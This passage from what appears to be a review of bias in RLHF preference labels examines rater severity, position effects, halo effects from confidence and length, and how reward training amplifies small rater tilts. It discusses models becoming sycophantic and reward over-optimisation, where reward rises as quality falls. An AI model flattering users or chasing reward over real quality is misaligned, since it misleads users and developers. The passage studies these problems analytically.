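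Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used a different set of 1,600 news summaries. They fitted one Rasch model to the scores of eight people (three experts and five crowd workers) and another to the scores of 17 small open-weight language models. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. Using only the seven larger language models raised the rank correlation slightly, to 0.41, and dropping the crowd workers as well raised it to 0.69. The Rasch model had already adjusted for differences in severity, so the crowd workers must have either judged less carefully than the experts or looked for different things.

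Cong and colleagues also examined what the Rasch models failed to explain. For each summary and criterion, they averaged the size of the differences between the actual scores and those the model predicted. A large average means that the judgment was hard for that group of raters, in that their scores scattered even after accounting for severity. The hard cases were mostly different for people and language models (correlation of 0.15). Judging whether a summary was factually consistent with its article was hard for the language models in 75% of cases and for people in 51%, while judging coherence was hard for the language models in 35% and for people in 57%. Averages from eight people are noisy, so the correlation would be well below 1 even if both groups struggled with the same summaries, but noise would not explain such large gaps in opposite directions on the two criteria.

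The largest of these datasets concerns hate speech. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. In this dataset, a higher score means a more hateful comment, so a "severe" rater is reluctant to call a comment hateful.

Human raters had trouble with the scales for the gravest questions. The question about genocide originally had five answer options, but the thresholds between them did not work properly, and the dataset's creators reduced the options to two. Nine language models had similar trouble with the questions about violence, genocide and dehumanisation. Their thresholds were out of order, so moving up to one option could take less hatefulness than moving up to the option below it. The models still agreed well with each other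 on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement), so agreement can be high even when a scale doesn't work as intended.

All nine models labeled comments hateful more readily than the median person did. They ranked the comments in nearly the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.92), so a developer who checked only the order would have missed the difference in severity.

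Sachdeva and Boudol also found that the models' severity depended on whom a comment targeted. Of 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. All nine models more readily judged comments about Muslims hateful, and most less readily judged comments about gay people hateful. Human raters show group effects too. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) used Rasch models to estimate raters' tendency to label comments as hate speech, and found it was significantly higher when a comment mentioned a group the rater considered competent (coefficient 0.07, standard error 0.013).

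Such a bias matters less for preference labels when both responses are about the same group, because it affects them equally. It matters more when only one response mentions the group or only one is a refusal.

### Items, raters or task format

Developers who see two raters disagree often assume that the item is ambiguous. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested this by having the same people rate the same material in two formats. Thirty-three computer science students rated 720 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset, with two students assigned to each pair. In one format, the students scored each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and said which was better and by how much.

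The two formats produced about the same level of agreement between raters. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for separate scores and 0.43 for comparisons, which is no evidence for developers' common assumption that comparisons are more reliable. This result is compatible with the argument about severity, because a severe rater and a lenient rater disagree about scores but can agree about which response is better. The students' agreement on the preferred response was slightly higher when they compared directly (59%) than when Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred it from each student's scores (54%).

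The students were often inconsistent between the two rating formats. The preference implied by a student's separate scores matched the same student's direct comparison in only 60% of cases, counting "no preference" as a third possible answer. The two preferences were opposite in about 12% of cases. In most of the mismatches, the student expressed a preference in one format and none in the other.

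Raters also disagreed on mostly different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two raters were at least three points apart. The ambiguous items in the two formats overlapped by 25%, and the paper concludes that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item. That conclusion is somewhat too strong. About one item in ten was ambiguous in each format, so chance alone would produce an overlap of roughly 11% to 15%, clearly below the actual figure. With only two raters per item, one careless answer can also make an easy item look ambiguous. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a developer can't identify the hard items from two ratings in a single format.

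Dsouza and Kovatchev also replaced the students with language models. The models agreed with each other more than the students did, perhaps because models vary less than people. They agreed moderately with the students on which response was better, but poorly on how much better it was.

### Which response comes first

The order in which a rater reads two responses may affect which one they choose. In the data for HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. If position caused the whole difference, its effect would be 0.13 on the Bradley-Terry scale. That would turn an even split into 53 to 47, but would barely change the result when one response is clearly better.

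Position may not be why raters favored the second response. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the second response may have made a stronger impression because it was more recent, but also that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Raters also gave the second response the higher helpfulness score more often (39.3%, against 33.9% for the first), which fits either explanation because they could see both responses when they scored them.

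In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, students comparing pairs of responses chose the first 43% of the time and the second 37%. When students scored each response separately, 23% of the responses that came first in the pairs received the top score, compared with 16% of those that came second. The first responses were therefore probably better, and position probably had little effect on the students' choices.

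The most direct test for a position effect is to show the same pair in both orders. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large study of how people and language models judge multilingual answers, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped. The human verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. This rules out a large position effect but not a small one. If up to 10% of verdicts followed position, one side could lead by up to 10 percentage points, more than the gap in HelpSteer2-Preference. However, the study found no general lean towards either option.

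These studies suggest that position shifts human preferences by no more than a few percentage points, at least when raters take their time. Developers can randomise the order of responses to keep this effect from favouring one kind of response.

### Earlier items, fatigue and drift

A rater's previous judgment can affect the next one. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes a 2022 experiment by Beck and colleagues in which raters decided whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Raters labeled 46.6% of the tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when it came second. One possible reason is that people who had already called a tweet offensive felt less need to call it hateful as well. The order changed the share of tweets labeled offensive by less than two percentage points.

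Language models can be sensitive to order too. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten hate-speech questions, so that the one about genocide came first, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to call comments hateful. For the most sensitive model, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers fell by almost half.

The previous item may matter as well as the previous question. A mediocre essay can look worse after a brilliant one, or better if the rater is still in a generous mood. Standard Rasch models ignore this because they treat severity as constant. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, add a term that lets a rater's bias depend on the quality of whatever the rater judged just before. A simplified version is

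$$\text{severity now} = \rho_j + \lambda_j\,\theta_{\text{previous}}$$

If $\lambda_j$ is positive, a good item makes the rater harsher on the next one. Suppose $\lambda_j$ is 0.3 and the rater's usual severity is zero. A response of average quality then passes 35% of the time after an excellent response (quality 2) and 65% of the time after a terrible one (quality -2). This effect would cancel in a side-by-side comparison, because both responses follow the same item, but not when a rater scores several responses to a prompt one after another, as OpenAI's raters did for InstructGPT, because each response then follows a different item.

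Mignemi and colleagues also let a rater's discrimination rise or fall smoothly over a session, which can represent practice or fatigue. A tired rater might notice less of the difference between two responses. If discrimination fell by half, a rater who normally picked the better response 73% of the time would pick it 62% of the time. Like random answers, this would weaken the preferences in the data without reversing them, unless tired raters all relied on the same shortcut.

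Measurements of fatigue in preference labelling are hard to find, though many people mention it as a source of bad labels. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025), a master's dissertation, tests a system that assigns work to raters according to their mood and tiredness, and reports fewer errors. But the raters were simulated, and the experiments assumed that fatigue would reduce their performance by 2% or 4%. The result shows that the system can use such information if fatigue works as assumed, but not how much fatigue affects real raters.

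There is also little evidence on drift over weeks. Because OpenAI changed its guidelines during the InstructGPT project, even a rater who followed them perfectly would have drifted. Raters may also grow stricter as they see more good answers, or learn which ratings get them into trouble with the client. No published study appears to have given raters the same pairs of chatbot responses at intervals over a long project and reported how their choices changed.

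Raters can drift in severity or in taste. If they become stricter towards everything, the comparisons they make on a given day are unaffected. Preferences that a developer derives from scores become unreliable, however, because scores a rater gave when lenient in March are not comparable with those the same rater gave when severe in May. If raters instead start to care more about brevity, both comparisons and scores change, and a reward model trained on all the data will learn an average of the old and new tastes.

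### Does distress change what raters reward?

More speculatively, the strain of the work may itself change raters' preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters who spend long periods under stress may come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort, a style they call "survival level emotional authenticity". These responses acknowledge the user's feelings in the first sentence, validate them unconditionally, mirror the user's emotion, and are slow to give practical advice.

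Distress could affect preference ratings in two ways. Raters might carry it over from other work, since companies that supply preference labels may also employ people to review violent or abusive material. Or the preference work might itself be upsetting, when prompts concern suicide, abuse or grief. The psychological part of the argument draws on research showing that people use their current feelings as information when they judge something, and on attachment theory, which holds that people in distress seek closeness and safety.

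To see how much this might matter, let $p_0$ be the share of raters who would normally prefer the comforting response, $f$ the fraction of labels that come from raters in a distressed state, and $\delta$ the change in preference that distress causes. The share in the pooled data is then

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

Suppose raters normally split evenly between a comforting response and an alternative, 20% of the labels come from distressed raters, and distress raises their preference for the comforting response by 15 percentage points. The share of all labels favouring that response rises from 50% to 53%, which adds about 0.12 to the gap between the two responses' scores. This is about as large as the possible position effect in HelpSteer2-Preference, but randomising the order of responses would not remove the effect of distress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration,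 and the real ones are unknown.

Like any shared bias, the shift would persist in a large dataset. If raters at the same company share the same conditions, their labels would be correlated, which makes the shift harder to measure. For example, if 1,000 raters worked in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the labels in a group, they would provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

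Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The right-hand column of the table gives a simpler explanation for each.

| Prediction | What else could produce it |
|---|---|
| The longer raters are exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation | Practice, new guidelines or a changing mix of prompts over the same period |
| Models show the comforting style most on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and least on neutral questions | Calm raters also want more warmth for a grieving user than for a tax question |
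| Models that learned from different groups of raters differ most on emotional prompts | Companies want their models to have different personalities |
| Affected models validate a distressed user's feelings far more than they redirect the user to advice or help | Guidelines that ask for this |
| On prompts at the border between emotional support and safety refusal, affected models offer support more often | A change in safety policy |

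Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The other four are about the behaviour of finished models, which has many causes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge this and list deliberate design, voice features, system prompts and users' projections as rival explanations. But they mainly compare their explanation with a weak rival, a general push towards warmth that affects all kinds of prompt about equally. Ordinary good manners alone would produce the uneven pattern they predict.

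The direction of the effect is also uncertain. People who read disturbing messages all day might become numb to them, hurry, or lose patience with emotional language. The formula allows for this because $\delta$ can be negative, but the predictions are based on the assumption that distress makes comfort more attractive.

There is no direct evidence yet that distress changes preference labels. Reports of psychological harm mainly concern content moderators and safety labellers, and it isn't known how many of them also compare chatbot responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have designed a pilot study that would measure comforting style in responses to 200 prompts from three successive versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B. The pilot would test whether their measures work, but not whether distressed raters caused the style. GPT-4o, another language model, supplied preference ratings for Tulu's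 training, so the pilot could at most detect a style passed from one model to another.

A company that records who gave each label and when could look for signs of the effect in data it already has. If raters' preferences stay stable within sessions and over time after the company adjusts for changes in topic, model and guidelines, the hypothesis becomes less likely. An experiment would be more convincing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing raters under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review. A gentler version would randomise only the order of the existing work, so that some raters see the upsetting prompts before a fixed set of comparisons and others see them afterwards. If distress has the predicted effect, the first group should choose the comforting responses more often.

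## Halo effects: length, confidence and agreement

A rater's general impression of a response may influence their scores for accuracy, clarity and helpfulness, which developers often ask for separately on the assumption that people can judge each quality independently. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this effect in 1920 and called it a halo. Army officers had rated their men on qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and Thorndike thought the scores were too closely correlated to be believable. He concluded that each officer had formed a general impression of a man and let it influence every rating.

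But good qualities often do go together. A fit soldier may also lead well, and a chatbot that gets its facts right may also write clearly, because a more capable model does both better. Psychometricians call this overlap true halo, or illusory halo when the raters create it themselves.

Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, list three sources of illusory halo. A rater may form a general impression, fix on one striking feature such as neat handwriting, or not understand how the criteria differ. With chatbot responses, the striking feature could be length, a confident tone or agreement with the user.

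### Telling a halo from a real correlation

Changing one attribute while holding the rest fixed can show that a halo is illusory. In *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 118 students watched a seven-minute interview with a Belgian psychology instructor. Half saw him act warm and respectful towards students, and half saw him act cold and distrustful. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. The group that saw the cold version also gave his mannerisms and accent worse ratings.

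He might have smiled more when acting warm, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both videos to 34 other students without sound. Their ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between the videos. The published statistics imply a gap in appearance ratings of less than 0.35 standard deviations without sound, compared with almost 0.9 with it. The silent test was small and could not cover his accent, but it suggests that a real difference in his appearance is unlikely to explain the larger gap.

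This effect is also stronger than guessing at a trait one can't observe, as someone may do when they see a photograph of an attractive person and assume that person is kind. These students could see the man's face, and his manner still affected how they rated it. Most denied that their liking for him had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version said the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

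When nobody can run an experiment, psychometricians fit a model and look for a pattern it can't explain. If the model is a many-facet Rasch model, one rater's leftover errors on different criteria should be unrelated. If they move together, the rater may have a halo. But Eckes and Jin warn that the usual statistics for this often give no clear answer, so they tried a model that sorts raters into two classes:

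$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - (1-x_j)(\delta_i + \tau_{ik}) - x_j\tau^*_k - \rho_j$$

For an ordinary rater, $x_j$ is 0 and the formula is a Rasch model in which each criterion has its own difficulty $\delta_i$ and thresholds $\tau_{ik}$. For a halo rater, $x_j$ is 1, so the criteria no longer differ in difficulty and all share one set of thresholds, $\tau^*_k$. Suppose raters pass or fail a response of average quality on accuracy, which has a difficulty of 1, and on politeness, which has a difficulty of -1. An ordinary rater of average severity passes it on accuracy 27% of the time and on politeness 73% of the time. A halo rater passes it half the time on each.

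Eckes and Jin applied the model to two sets of essays from a German language exam. In the second set, it flagged three of the 12 raters as possible halo raters. However, the model fitted the data no better than the basic Rasch model, so the evidence that those three showed a halo effect is modest. The method needs criteria that differ in difficulty, since otherwise raters with and without a halo effect would produce similar scores. Like the basic model, it can't detect a halo that all raters share.

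A third approach is to give each criterion to a different rater, so that one person's impression can't carry over from one score to another. According to Eckes and Jin, *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores* (2015) found less evidence of illusory halo with this design. It costs more, and it can't detect a halo that raters share either.

Removing a halo isn't always an improvement. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of interview ratings, notes that a general impression can make specific ratings more valid if the impression is accurate. A rater who can't check a medical answer but notices that it is careful and well organised might judge it better by trusting that impression than by guessing.

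### Confidence

The best evidence of a halo in ratings of chatbot responses comes from *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The researchers asked people from Prolific to check responses for specific errors, and included some responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them than in the other responses. Raters had been told to pass a response on factuality if it was correct but off topic. They may have disliked these responses in general or confused the criteria. Eckes and Jin would count either as a source of halo.

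In their main experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five language models hidden instructions about style. The instructions were to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to be cautious and uncertain, to use complex language, or to use simple language. One group of raters looked for errors, a second scored overall quality and a third judged how assertive and complex the responses were. The researchers then checked 300 responses themselves. The table leaves out refusals, which were much more common under the cautious instruction.

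| Instruction to the model | Raters found a factual error | The researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |

Raters reported about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did in ordinary responses. They reported a little over half as many as the researchers in cautious responses and about a tenth as many in confident ones. The confident responses seemed the most accurate to raters, although the researchers found about twice as many errors in them as in the cautious ones. Complexity made little difference to how many factual errors raters reported.

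The comparison with the researchers' own labels is essential because the instructions changed more than tone. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But the researchers knew their hypothesis and checked only 300 responses. If they divided these evenly, they saw about 60 of each kind, and the numbers of confident and cautious responses with errors differed by fewer than ten. This makes the exact ratios unreliable, though the direction of the result is believable.

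It is less clear why raters judged confident responses as they did. Their instructions were to look facts up, and they may have skipped this when a response sounded confident, which would be a shortcut more than a change in perception. Repetition helps to separate these explanations because a rater can see it without looking anything up. Raters found repetition in 1.2% of confident responses, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. For ordinary responses, the figures were 3.2% and 5.1%. These percentages also rest on a handful of responses, but they suggest that a confident tone can keep raters from noticing even visible flaws, much as the instructor's manner changed how students saw his face.

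Confidence improves a response when it matches the chance of being right. A doctor who is sure of a diagnosis should say so, and a chatbot that hedges everything is tiresome and uninformative. Raters scored assertive responses higher overall (correlation of 0.68), and some of this may be deserved, since better responses may also sound more assured. In the experiment, though, confidence came from an instruction, so raters could not use it to judge accuracy.

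Later evidence on hedging is less worrying, but also less direct. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 responses that PRISM participants scored from 1 to 100, comparing responses to the same prompt. Phrases expressing caution or caveats had practically no association with the score (0.05 points per standard deviation). Refusals and disclaimers about being an AI lowered it by 2.1 points. So participants didn't seem to mark responses down for caveats alone. But counting phrases is a crude way to measure confidence, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the responses were true, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that raters miss errors in confident responses.

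### Length

Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of responses and found that length had the strongest association with scores. Responses one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher after they adjusted for the model, the response's position on the screen and the other features. Lists and headings were associated with a 1.9-point increase. When participants later compared two responses from the same model, the association with length was weaker (1.8 points) but still clear. Chen and colleagues also cite studies in which reward models and LLM judges favour longer responses.

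Participants perceived longer responses as more "factual and informative", while the number of names and figures per hundred words had almost no bearing on that perception. This is probably partly a halo effect. However, a longer response with the same density of facts contains more facts in total, so it is more informative. Without checking what the extra words contained, we can't tell from the correlation whether participants were showing a halo effect or judging correctly.

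Participants also had good reasons to want longer responses in this dataset. The median response had only 57 words, and wanting more than that on a controversial topic isn't necessarily a preference for padding. An automatic search of participants' comments found that 24% of participants had asked at least once for longer or more detailed responses, and 7% for shorter ones. The search missed most indirect requests, so both figures are probably too low. People who had asked for shorter responses in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, which suggests that at least part of the effect is a real preference that differs between people.

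In the data from Hosking and colleagues, raters' quality scores rose with response length until repetition became a problem, then fell.

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) compared how length affects ratings when people read a response and when they hear it. They used 100 pairs of responses from PRISM, which some people read and others heard in a synthetic voice. After exclusions, 94 participants remained, and about nine rated each response in each format. A response one standard deviation longer scored 4.9 points higher among readers and 3.5 points higher among listeners. The words were identical, so the difference must come from the format.

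The effect may be smaller among listeners because a long written answer looks thorough at a glance, while a spoken one doesn't give that impression. It may also be smaller because readers can skim a long answer, but these listeners had to hear all of it at least once. In that case, the difference reflects a sensible dislike of listening to long answers and doesn't show that the readers were biased.

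The reduction in length bias was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it depended on the voice. When Broukhim and colleagues repeated the test on 30 of the prompts with other voices, the effect of length ranged from 1.8 points with a male voice to 6.7 with the most expressive one. For readers, the effect on the same prompts was 5.3 points. A developer therefore couldn't count on removing length bias by having raters listen.

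Going by average scores, readers and listeners also favored the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce, though they agreed more often when preferences were strong. Some disagreement would occur even between two groups of readers. If both formats measured the same preference as reliably as they measured the scores of individual responses (0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text), the two groups should have agreed on about 78 prompts. The difference between two similar responses is usually harder to measure than either score, so the expected number is probably lower. Broukhim and colleagues could have found it by comparing one half of the readers with the other.

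However, noise alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. For the 40 prompts that made sense only with the previous turn, the winner differed between formats 68% of the time, more than chance would produce. For the other 60, it differed 35% of the time. Readers' comments more often mentioned "detail", while listeners' more often mentioned "user" and "help". Preferences that people give while reading may therefore be a poor guide for training a voice assistant.

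### Agreement with the user

Researchers call a language model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked whether human preferences encourage sycophancy. They took pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, described them using 23 features, such as whether a response matched the user's beliefs, and used logistic regression to predict which response the rater had chosen. The regression was correct for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. With the other features held constant, raters were more likely to choose a response that matched the user's beliefs.

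This shows that agreement predicts choices, but users are often right, and a response should agree with a user who says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated cases by whether the user's claim was valid. They used a language model to assess each claim and to place each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test examples, the model's labels for inappropriate agreement matched the majority label of three researchers 92% of the time.

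For each dataset, Bhattacharjee and colleagues took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The table shows this gap in percentage points.

| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
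| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | -2.3 |

The two responses agreed with the user equally in 40% to 70% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. When they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and appears mostly where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

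That conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena, where the gap was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Chatbot Arena's voters are members of the public who judge responses to their own messages, so they were deciding whether a chatbot should have contradicted them. HH-RLHF raters were paid to choose as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values across five countries. People plausibly enjoy agreement more when the opinion is their own. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and models, and some rows could rest on little more than 100 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of roughly 14 points.

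The stakes of the user's claim had no consistent effect either. As they rose, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF.

Sharma and colleagues adjusted for other features of the responses but did not separate justified from unjustified agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did separate them but reported unadjusted differences, so a more agreeable response may have won because it was also longer or better written. Together, the two analyses make it likely that raters modestly prefer agreement, and that some of this preference extends to claims that deserve correction. Training can amplify even a modest preference under conditions set out in a mathematical analysis that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise.

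Agreement also has several parts. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that an assistant can be supportive and still criticise. In the earlier example, a response could sympathise with a user who hates their job while advising them not to quit before finding another. A rater who prefers this response to one that bluntly refuses to sympathise has rewarded kindness, but a single agreeableness scale may not distinguish that from rewarding flattery.

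### Separating preference from bias

Asking raters why they chose a response won't settle whether they were biased. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's study were unaware of the halo effect in their own ratings. In PRISM, participants' stated reasons closely followed how factual or helpful they thought the response was, but had little to do with its measured length. A rater who says they chose a long answer because it was informative may be honestly reporting an impression that its length created.

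A better test is to change what raters know, or change only the suspect feature, and see whether they still make the same choice. The table gives one possible experiment for each feature.

| Feature | When it is part of quality | Experiment | Result that would indicate bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The answer is as likely to be right as it sounds | Write the same claims in a confident and a cautious style, and give half the raters a fact-check | Raters prefer the confident version of a false claim only when they have no fact-check |
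| Length | The extra text contains something the user can use | Add useful detail to one copy of an answer and empty restatement to another | Raters prefer both copies to the original |
| Agreement | The user is right, or the question is about the user's own tastes | Keep the two answers the same and reverse the factual belief that the user states | Raters switch to whichever answer matches the belief |

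The last experiment needs a question with a known answer, because the best response to other questions can depend on the user's opinion. For example, a restaurant recommendation should change if the user says they hate fish.

Some raters would keep their choice even with full information. For example, a person may still prefer to hear a reassuring answer after learning that it is false. This is a real preference, not a halo effect, but a developer who wants the ratings to measure truthfulness would still be wrong to train on it.

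## How biased labels change reward models and trained systems

A slight preference among raters can become a near-constant tendency in the model trained on their judgments. The reward model first learns the preference, and reinforcement learning then exaggerates it. Both steps follow from formulas that developers use, so we can calculate the effect for a simple case and compare it with what happens in practice.

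### From a 60-40 tilt to 96% of responses

Suppose every response has a quality $q$ and either has some feature, such as flattery ($f = 1$), or lacks it ($f = 0$). All raters share a bias that adds $b$ to the score of any response with the feature. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they choose A over B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big((q_A - q_B) + b(f_A - f_B)\big)$$

As explained earlier, training converts vote shares into score gaps. With enough labels and a flexible enough network, the gap between the rewards will equal the expression inside the large brackets for every pair, so the reward model has learned

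$$r = q + bf$$

plus a constant that makes no difference.

Reinforcement learning then looks for the model $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this step. The KL term, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from it, as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses $\pi$ gives. $\beta$ sets the price of moving. At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total, so $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ must be the same for every response. Rearranging this gives a known formula, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, take as their starting point:

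$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting $q + bf$ for $r$ shows that the bias multiplies the odds that a response has the feature by $e^{b/\beta}$, compared with the same training on unbiased labels.

Suppose the feature does not affect quality and appears in 30% of responses before training (odds of 0.43). If $b$ is 0.4, raters choose the response with the feature 60% of the time when quality is equal. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the multiplier is $e^4$, or about 55. Training then raises the odds to 23.4, so the feature appears in 96% of responses.

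The table shows the share of responses with the feature after training, for this tilt and a smaller one.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Raters split 53-47 ($b = 0.12$) | Raters split 60-40 ($b = 0.4$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 96% |
| 0.02 | 99% | practically 100% |

Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02 for InstructGPT. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), described below, used 0.1 for one training method and started at 0.01 for another. But multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so these settings are comparable only if the rewards are on the same scale.

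The multiplier applies to real quality too. A response that is better by 0.4 also becomes 55 times more likely relative to its rival, which is what developers want. RLHF isn't meant to reproduce the raters' vote shares, and Xiao and colleagues point out that it would do so only if $\beta$ were 1 and the starting model gave every response the same probability. With no penalty, a 51-49 split would lead the model to give the majority's answer every time. This is harmless if the majority is right about quality, but if the raters differ only in taste, the model would always use the majority's preferred style.

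Differences in quality can also offset a bias. Suppose flattery makes a response worse by 0.3 in the raters' own judgment, but their bias adds 0.4. With $\beta$ at 0.1, unbiased labels would have reduced flattery from 30% of responses to 2%, whereas the biased labels increase it to 54%. If flattery lowered quality by more than 0.4, it would become less common despite the bias, but would remain more common than with unbiased labels.

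### Where real training departs from the formula

The calculation assumes that training reaches the best solution. In practice, developers stop sooner, often on purpose, so the feature spreads less than the formula predicts. Training also can't amplify a feature that the starting model never produces, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero. Direct preference optimisation has the same multiplier in theory. It treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that this expression is undefined for responses the starting model would never give.

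The other large assumption is that the reward model learns the raters' preferences exactly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) tested this with pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset, disagreed with the majority judgment on 39.4% of the pairs.

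Even a reward model that had learned a bias of 0.4 perfectly would disagree with the majority of three raters on 35% of pairs of equal quality. It would always give the higher score to the response with the feature, but only 60% of raters would choose that response, and a majority of three would do so 65% of the time.

The disagreement exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness, however, so the reward models mostly favoured the opposite response from the one people chose. They could not have done so if they had learned those people's tastes. In a sample of the training data, the response with jargon had won 54.4% of the comparisons in which only one response used it. One likely reason is that jargon often appears in knowledgeable answers, so the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which uses the same training data, similarly describes reward models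 relying on surface cues that predict the chosen response. Rewards can therefore be biased for reasons other than biased raters. Disagreement was only about 15% for list formatting, and the reward models favoured flattery about as often as people did.

Zhang and colleagues traced a bias from preference labels to a trained reward model. They removed every response with lists from a set of comparisons labelled by GPT-4, then added a few pairs in which a response with a list beat the same response without one. Before the addition, the reward model scored the response with a list higher in 51% of test pairs. This rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, about 100 pairs at most, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. An equally small addition of pairs favouring bold text raised the rate for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

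So few pairs were enough because $b$ depends on how often the feature wins when only one response has it, not on how common such pairs are. The list won in every added pair, and no other pairs contradicted them, so the fit keeps improving as $b$ increases. The experiment shows that a consistent bias can be learned from very little data, but real raters don't choose lists every time, so it doesn't show how large a bias ordinary labels would produce.

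Zhang and colleagues then used such reward models to train language models with 8 billion parameters, and the trained models used lists and bold text more often. The increase was larger when the reward model scored new responses throughout training than when the language model learned from one fixed batch. A model that generates new responses throughout training will find what scores well, and adding a list is easier than improving the content.

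### When the score rises and quality falls

The calculation treated lists and flattery as either present or absent, but a feature like length can keep growing. Suppose extra paragraphs add useful detail at first and padding later, while raters' bias adds 0.4 for each paragraph, whether it is useful or not.

| Extra paragraphs | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
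| 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.6 |

Early in training, the reward and the quality rise together. Once the response grows past two paragraphs, its quality falls back to where it started while the reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The developer sees only the reward, so they can't tell from the training record when to stop. A larger $\beta$ helps by keeping the model closer to its original length, but it also limits real improvements.

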